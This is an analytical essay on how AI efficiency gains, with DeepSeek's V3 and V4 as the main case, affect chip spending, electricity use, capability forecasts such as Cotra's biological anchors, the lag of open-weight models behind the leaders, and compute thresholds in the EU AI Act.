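Customers can also respond by buying better AI instead of more of it. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model at GPT-4's level fell about 1,000x in two years. Yet the average price customers paid hardly changed during 2025, staying close to $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Over the year, the capability score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Many customers had evidently moved to better models at about the same price.

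When the average price stays flat, spending grows as fast as usage. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that companies' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025.

This appetite for quality has limits. At the end of 2025, 90% of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, while the best available model scored above 0.7. People paid for near-frontier models when programming but often chose much weaker ones for translation and role-play. The market for those uses may already be approaching the kind of saturation that Epoch AI described.

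### Spending and chips since January 2025

The investors' prediction held up poorly over the next year and a half. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77%, from $410 billion in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, later raised their plans further. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (2026) reports that the chipmaker's revenue for the quarter to 26 July was $96.2 billion, 106% higher than a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $89 billion of that revenue.

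Chips have also been scarce. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications, summarises a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. During such a shortage, a company that makes its model twice as efficient can use the spare chips to serve waiting customers. It has little reason to cancel chip orders, which is roughly what Colello of Morningstar argued on the day of the market fall.

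This record fits the rebound view, but it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the spending. Demand for AI would have grown even at constant prices, because models improved, companies built new products and competitors were afraid of falling behind. If that separate growth multiplies demand by D, then

change in spending = D × g^(e−1).

The planned increase from $410 billion to $725 billion is a factor of 1.77. With a 4x efficiency gain (g) and no separate growth, this implies an elasticity of 1.4, a clear Jevons effect. But an elasticity of 0.5 fits equally well if separate growth (D) was a factor of 3.5. In that case, efficiency halved what spending would otherwise have been, but the separate growth hid this. If g was Zhu's 1.7x instead of 4x, again with no separate growth, the implied elasticity is about 2.1.

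A better test would compare similar markets in which AI became cheaper at different times. Total spending doesn't allow that comparison, and it also includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. These companies plan data centres years ahead, so some of the 2025 spending must reflect decisions made before V3. The amount of computation a dollar buys also changes. Epoch AI found that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026.

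The spending rules out the simplest version of the investors' fear, that cheap training would soon reduce chip orders, but orders could still fall later. Forecasters could have made much the same argument about computers in 1999, before spending on them fell.

### Electricity

Electricity use depends on how much computing people do and how much energy each operation takes. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that the workload of data centres grew by 340% over an earlier period while their energy use grew by only 20% to 70%. Energy use per unit of work therefore fell by a factor of 2.6 to 3.7.

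The paper credits efficiency with holding energy use down. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that cheaper computing encouraged people to use so much more that the savings rarely reduced total energy use. Both interpretations fit the same numbers. If efficiency had caused all the growth in workload, the implied elasticity would be 1.1 to 1.6, and efficiency would have increased energy use. If most of the growth would have happened anyway, energy use would have been much higher without the improvements.

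*Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025), published three months after the market fall, projected that electricity use by all data centres would rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030, or roughly 15% a year. The agency expected this growth even though it knew about DeepSeek. It is too early to say whether the projection was right. Chip sales since then suggest strong growth, but electricity use should grow more slowly than computing because newer chips do more work with each unit of energy.

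*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* warns that this protection may weaken as chips and cooling systems approach physical limits. There will be less energy to save on each operation, so electricity use will follow the amount of computing more closely. Better algorithms could still reduce the number of operations, but people might use the saving to do more computing.

### The largest training runs

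*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown about 2.4x a year since 2016. If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

V3's $5.6 million training cost has little bearing on that forecast, which concerned only the most expensive runs. Meta had already used far more compute to train Llama 3.1 405B than DeepSeek used for V3. Refuting the forecast would require showing that the largest runs had stopped getting more expensive.

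Later evidence on whether training costs have kept to the 2.4x trend is mixed. Outsiders can't check directly, because the leading American companies rarely publish those costs. Rising capital spending shows that the companies could afford larger training runs, but it is poor evidence that they paid for them. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the leading AI laboratories still didn't use most of the world's AI compute, and what they do use also has to cover experiments and inference. Ho observed that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which counts somewhat against the forecast. If developers have found better uses for additional chips than a larger final training run, training costs could fall behind the trend while total spending keeps rising.

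#### What DeepSeek did with its own savings

DeepSeek is a useful case because it publishes enough for outsiders to estimate its training compute. The figures in *DeepSeek-V4* imply that pre-training V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3. That would cost about $16 million at V3's computing speed and $2 per chip hour.

DeepSeek could have saved money by training only the smaller V4-Flash. With 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, that model took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter less than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash's base model still beat that of V3.2, V3's successor, on most benchmarks. But DeepSeek trained the much larger model as well. Including V4.1-Flash, its published pre-training runs in 2026 total about 16.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as V3.

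DeepSeek similarly presents V4's inference savings on long texts as a way to make million-token inputs routine and to let models reason for longer. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2, so a customer who has it write four times as many tokens uses slightly more computation than with V3.2.

This is what the rebound view predicts, though DeepSeek had other reasons to train larger models. It was trying to catch up with American companies that were also improving, and it might have tripled its compute even without V4's new methods. It also seems to have been short of chips throughout, and a company short of chips will find other uses for any that a better method frees up.

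## How efficiency gains change forecasts of AI capability

DeepSeek put much of what it saved into larger models, so its efficiency gains made its models more capable. How much V3 should have changed a capability forecast depends on how the forecaster made it. Some forecasters multiply explicit growth rates for compute and efficiency, and V3 could have been a sign that one of those rates was too low. Others extend the trend in past test results, which already reflects the better methods that models used each year.

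### Counting a gain once

In a compute-based forecast, effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by efficiency. If physical compute grows 4x a year and efficiency improves 3x a year, effective compute grows 12x a year. If efficiency improves 10x a year, which is Ho's best guess, it grows 40x.

Suppose that, with today's methods, training a system to do a particular job would take 1,000 times as much compute as today's largest training run. The wait in years is ln(1,000) divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

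| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years until 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4x | 5.0 |
| 3x | 12x | 2.8 |
| 10x | 40x | 1.9 |

V3 could change this forecast's starting point or its assumed rate of efficiency improvement. In the full-year comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, V3 cost about a third of what the trend implied. If the leading companies adopted its methods and immediately became 3x more efficient, the system would arrive about five months sooner (ln 3 / ln 12 = 0.44 years). If a forecaster instead raised the yearly efficiency gain from 3x to 10x, the date would move forward by 11 months. For a target a million times away, the higher rate would move the date forward by almost two years, while the one-time gain would still move it by five months.

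Even the five-month shift assumes that the leading companies lacked V3's methods. If they already had equally good ones, as Epoch AI's guess of a six-month lead suggests, their existing models already included the gain and the forecast date wouldn't move at all.

Other forecasts extrapolate the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, timed by how long skilled people need for it. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extends such a trend, with the horizon doubling every 170 days, and projects that models will complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in four years. Four years allows 8.6 doublings, which lengthen the horizon almost 390-fold. If a month means 167 working hours, the starting horizon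 must have been about 26 minutes.

The 170-day doubling time already reflects growth in both compute and efficiency, although neither appears in the calculation. If effective compute was growing 12x a year, each doubling of the horizon took about a 3.2x increase. The trend therefore already includes a 10x rise in effective compute every 11 months, achieved partly through more efficient methods. Adding a separate 10x gain for DeepSeek's V3 would count some of that progress twice and bring the forecast date forward by two doublings, or 11 months.

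An adjustment makes sense if future gains will differ from those in the fitted period. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) combines the two methods for this reason. The forecasters use METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute a system needs before it can do all of an AI company's coding, then project compute and efficiency separately. They object to simply extending a straight line over calendar time because growth in compute could slow, AI systems could speed up AI research, and each doubling of task length might be easier than the last.

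In Redwood's example, if physical compute grew 2x a year instead of 4x, effective compute would grow 6x a year, each doubling would take 236 days, and what took four years would take five and a half.

Changes to a forecasting model can also shift a forecast more than new data does. Between April and December 2025, the same forecasters rebuilt their model, and their median date for the full automation of coding became three to five years later. They say that better modelling, mainly of how much AI speeds up AI research, changed their views more than new evidence did.

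### How an efficiency assumption made one forecast years too late

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released a draft report on when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning a model with effects at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described her numbers as "very much in flux", but the report became the best-known compute-based forecast of its time.

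She first estimated how much compute such a model would need with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology, which gave the forecast its name, biological anchors. Epoch AI lists them in a guide to the report:

| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
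| The same, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| The same, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

Then she estimated when a developer could afford that much. She assumed that spending on the largest runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years, an efficiency gain of 1.3x to 1.4x a year. Together, these estimates gave a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and a chance of about 8% before 2030.

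The efficiency gain of 1.68x a year that Amodei cites came mainly from one study. Hernandez and Brown took six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required halved every 16 months.

Cotra assumed a slower rate of algorithmic progress for transformative AI. She argued that researchers can directly optimise for a narrow test such as image recognition, but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate progress in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

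Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with a 2025 review by John Crox, based on Epoch AI's data. She was nearly right about spending and chip prices, but effective compute grew 10.7x a year, not the 3.6x that she and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, had expected. The largest error was in efficiency, which she had assumed would grow about 1.3x a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3x.

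In a simplified version of her calculation, effective compute has to grow 3 × 10^11 times, from the about 10^23 FLOP used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to her most heavily weighted anchor of 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6x | 20.6 |
| Only efficiency corrected, from 1.3x to 3x | 8.3x | 12.5 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7x | 11.1 |

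Her own date was later than the first row implies, partly because she capped each kind of growth. Still, efficiency accounts for about eight of the nine and a half years between the first and last rows.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the underestimate to the choice of test, which was matching AlexNet's performance. By 2019, researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on that task, while many remained on the hardest tasks. Measured rates of efficiency improvement can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. If that explanation is right, Cotra had plausible reasons for assuming a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's, but she should have assumed a faster one.

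Some critics had already noticed this weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the efficiency forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected faster progress than she did. He also thought the model understated the uncertainty because it used fixed values for efficiency and chip prices instead of a range of possible rates.

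His second criticism applies to the corrected version too, because Epoch AI's 3x is only one estimate from a very wide range. Replacing Cotra's 1.3x with exactly 3x repeats her mistake in a milder form. With everything else corrected, an efficiency gain of 2x a year would put the date in the last row at 2033, and 10x a year would put it at 2027.

The correction also explains less of the change in forecasts than people sometimes claim. Davidson's model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research, originally put full automation of the economy at around 2040. Astral Codex Ten reports that the date becomes 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but that result depends on two changes Crox made. Faster growth in compute and efficiency moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from his judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate a few per cent of AI research.

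In 2022, Cotra herself moved her median from 2050 to 2040, again mostly for reasons other than efficiency. Her first reason was that AI might not need to do every kind of scientific work to be transformative, because automating most AI research would speed up everything else. She also found that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much useful compute in 2020 as she had assumed. She treated faster efficiency gains mainly as a possible result of more investment and automated research. In hindsight, her original efficiency assumption had made her forecast roughly a decade too late, but correcting it played little part in her revision.

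### Whether DeepSeek broke a capability trend

Capability began improving faster around this time, though not because of V3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

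METR's figure is the less certain of the two. A correction in March 2026 lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Depending on the doubling time, the 8.6 doublings in Redwood's example take four years (at 170 days each), three years (at 4.2 months) or just over two years (at 89 days).

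V3 can't have caused either change. It came out eight months after the break Epoch AI identified, and it wasn't close to the top of the index. V3 scores 132, while OpenAI's o1, released in full the same month, scores 142. The best models also didn't improve any faster after DeepSeek published its methods. By September 2026, the best score was 166, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI. That is 24 points above o1 in 21 months, or about 14 a year, slightly below the rate Epoch AI had measured before.

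#### Reasoning training as the cause

Reasoning training is the most likely explanation. R1-Zero gained 62 percentage points on the AIME without any change to its pre-training, and companies did scale up reasoning training at the expense of pre-training. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Redwood Research similarly interpreted GPT-5 as a sign that OpenAI expected weak returns from pre-training compared with reinforcement learning. If a company's models keep improving on schedule while its training runs shrink, something other than growth in training compute is sustaining the pace.

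The dates fit less well. The estimated break in April 2024 came five months before o1-preview, so reasoning models can't explain the first months of faster progress. But few models set a new record in any given year, so the estimate could easily be off by several months. Better data and higher spending may also have contributed. Reasoning training helps most on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. These make up much of what benchmarks test, so the index may overstate how much faster models improved at other work.

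Astral Codex Ten also connects the bend in METR's trend with models that think for longer before they answer. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to Cotra that he expected some new paradigm to make calculations like hers irrelevant, much as nobody could have calculated from the technology of 1900 when aeroplanes would fly. Astral Codex Ten argues that the change in 2024 was too small to count as such a paradigm. Progress still follows a measurable trend, though a steeper one, and the difference barely shows on a scale that runs from 10^23 to 10^41 FLOP.

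The acceleration was large enough to change forecasts for the next few years. If 15 points a year is 90% faster than before, the old rate was about 8 points a year. At that rate, the 24-point gain from o1 to Astra would have taken three years, until the end of 2027, but it took 21 months. A forecast based on the old rate is therefore off by more than a year, and the error grows for as long as the faster rate lasts. By comparison, V3's cost justified a one-time shift of five months at most, and possibly none.

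A forecaster in January 2025 should therefore have paid the most attention to o1, then to R1, and the least to V3. R1 confirmed that reasoning training worked outside OpenAI and cost little to start, so many companies could scale it up at the same time.

The faster rate may not last. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reasoning training at the pace of that time for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. Epoch AI inferred that the exceptional progress of 2024 and 2025 could soon slow. The index shows no clear slowdown as of September 2026, but the two years don't end until early 2027.

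### More developers at a given level, while the leaders move on

A forecast for the most capable models says little about who else can build something nearly as good. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separated the two a year before V3. They write

performance = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is spending on training compute, f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. Either improvement has two effects. Under the access effect, a given performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The other is the performance effect, part of Epoch AI's argument about spending: a given budget, however large, buys a better model.

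Their example of the access effect is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test. Training it cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year, including the gains from better hardware. Reactions to V3 in January 2025 focused almost entirely on this effect. They paid much less attention to the performance effect, which is why a cheap model needn't threaten the leading developers.

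Amodei's illustrative curve shows both effects. One developer spends $100 million and scores 60%, while another spends $10 million and scores 40%. After a 10x efficiency gain, the second developer can score 60% for $10 million, which previously took $100 million. The first developer now scores 80%, so the gap is still 20 points.

Efficiency alone therefore preserves the leader's advantage without widening it. Pilz and colleagues think leaders have usually pulled further ahead mainly by raising their spending faster than everyone else and keeping some of their best methods private. If the first developer in the example also raised its budget to $1 billion, it would score 100% and the gap would double to 40 points.

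That lead disappears if performance can't improve beyond a certain point. Another 10x gain would take the second developer to 80%, and a third gain would take it to 100%, where the first developer has been all along. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling and give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

DeepSeek also sped up access independently of the curve by publishing the weights of V3, R1 and V4, so anyone with enough hardware can run them without paying for training. Pilz and colleagues note that such a release can't be undone, whereas a company that keeps its weights can still change or withdraw its service.

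#### How far behind open models are

If both effects are real, models with public weights should keep matching old performance records while other models set new ones. The time they take to match a record measures the balance between the two effects.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the most capable models by a year or less on several measures. This is strong evidence for the access effect, because such a chip is far weaker than the hardware that runs the leading models.

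DeepSeek claims a shorter lag for its largest model, V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* puts it "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the leaders, based on results slightly below those of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is the company's own figure, and it applies to reasoning benchmarks with the model at its most expensive setting. V4-Pro was further behind Gemini on knowledge tests. On agent tasks it did slightly worse than the best closed models, and DeepSeek's internal tests placed it between two older Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

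DeepSeek's report on its model puts the company 3 to 6 months behind the leaders, but unconfirmed minutes of its 2026 investor meeting give a lag of 12 to 18 months. If the leaders' effective compute grows 12x a year, the shorter lag is a gap of about 1.9x to 3.5x, and the longer one is a gap of 12x to 42x. DeepSeek had reason to give a short lag in a report that advertises its model and a long one while it was raising money. The two figures may also measure different things. A company can nearly match the leaders on reasoning benchmarks, where the training method is public and answers are easy to check, and still be much further behind in general usefulness or behind its rivals' unreleased models.

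The longer lag is roughly what we would expect if DeepSeek's methods were as good as the leaders'. According to the minutes, DeepSeek has about a twentieth of the leaders' computing power. If that means their current power, equally good methods would put DeepSeek where the leaders were when their effective compute was a twentieth of today's. At 12x growth a year, that was 14 or 15 months ago. To lag by only 3 to 6 months with so little compute, DeepSeek would need methods about 6 to 11 times as efficient as the leaders', or help from distillation.

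The access effect has strong support, since powerful open models trail the leaders by no more than about a year and a half in every estimate. The leaders have also kept improving, rising from 142 to 166 on Epoch AI's index. It is harder to tell whether the gap is widening, because the estimates come from different authors and use different models and tests.

The length of the lag matters for safety as well as for business. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in other people's software, to appear first in models from the biggest spenders and spread later. Before they spread, a leading company can warn others and use its better model to repair the software. A three-month lag leaves very little time for this, and an 18-month lag leaves much more. In biology, where attack may be much easier than defence, they doubt that even a better model would be enough.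 Epoch AI describes a scenario with a short lag, in which novices could afford to train their own model capable of helping them develop a biological weapon soon after the first such model appears.

### Laws that set a limit in FLOP

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer supervision. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

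| Model | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |

V3 is more capable than Llama 3.1 405B on Epoch AI's index, yet the presumption covers Llama and not V3. V4-Flash is an even clearer case. Its pre-training used a quarter of the limit, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a larger reasoning budget, it performs about as well on reasoning tasks as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Part of that performance comes from compute the model uses to answer, which a limit on training compute doesn't count.

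V4-Pro is below the Act's compute threshold only if pre-training alone counts. The Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and DeepSeek did a lot more training after pre-training. It trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, partly by reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into one. R1's reasoning training added about 5% to the compute used for V3. If V4-Pro's later training added the same share to its estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, the total would be 10.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the threshold. The pre-training estimate is also a rule-of-thumb figure and could be off by more than the 3% that separates it from the threshold.

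The European Commission can designate a model below the limit that it judges capable enough, and it can change the limit. But the access effect and the performance effect require opposite changes. To keep covering models of a fixed capability while efficiency improves 3x a year, the Commission would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after three years, which would cover many small developers. To keep covering only the largest training runs while compute grows 4x a year, it would have to raise the limit to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP over the same period.

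Pilz and colleagues suggest handling new capabilities separately from those that have already spread. Supervising the developers that spend the most addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", because those developers reach new capabilities first. For capabilities that have already spread, Pilz and colleagues put more weight on early warning and on defences that work no matter who trained the model.
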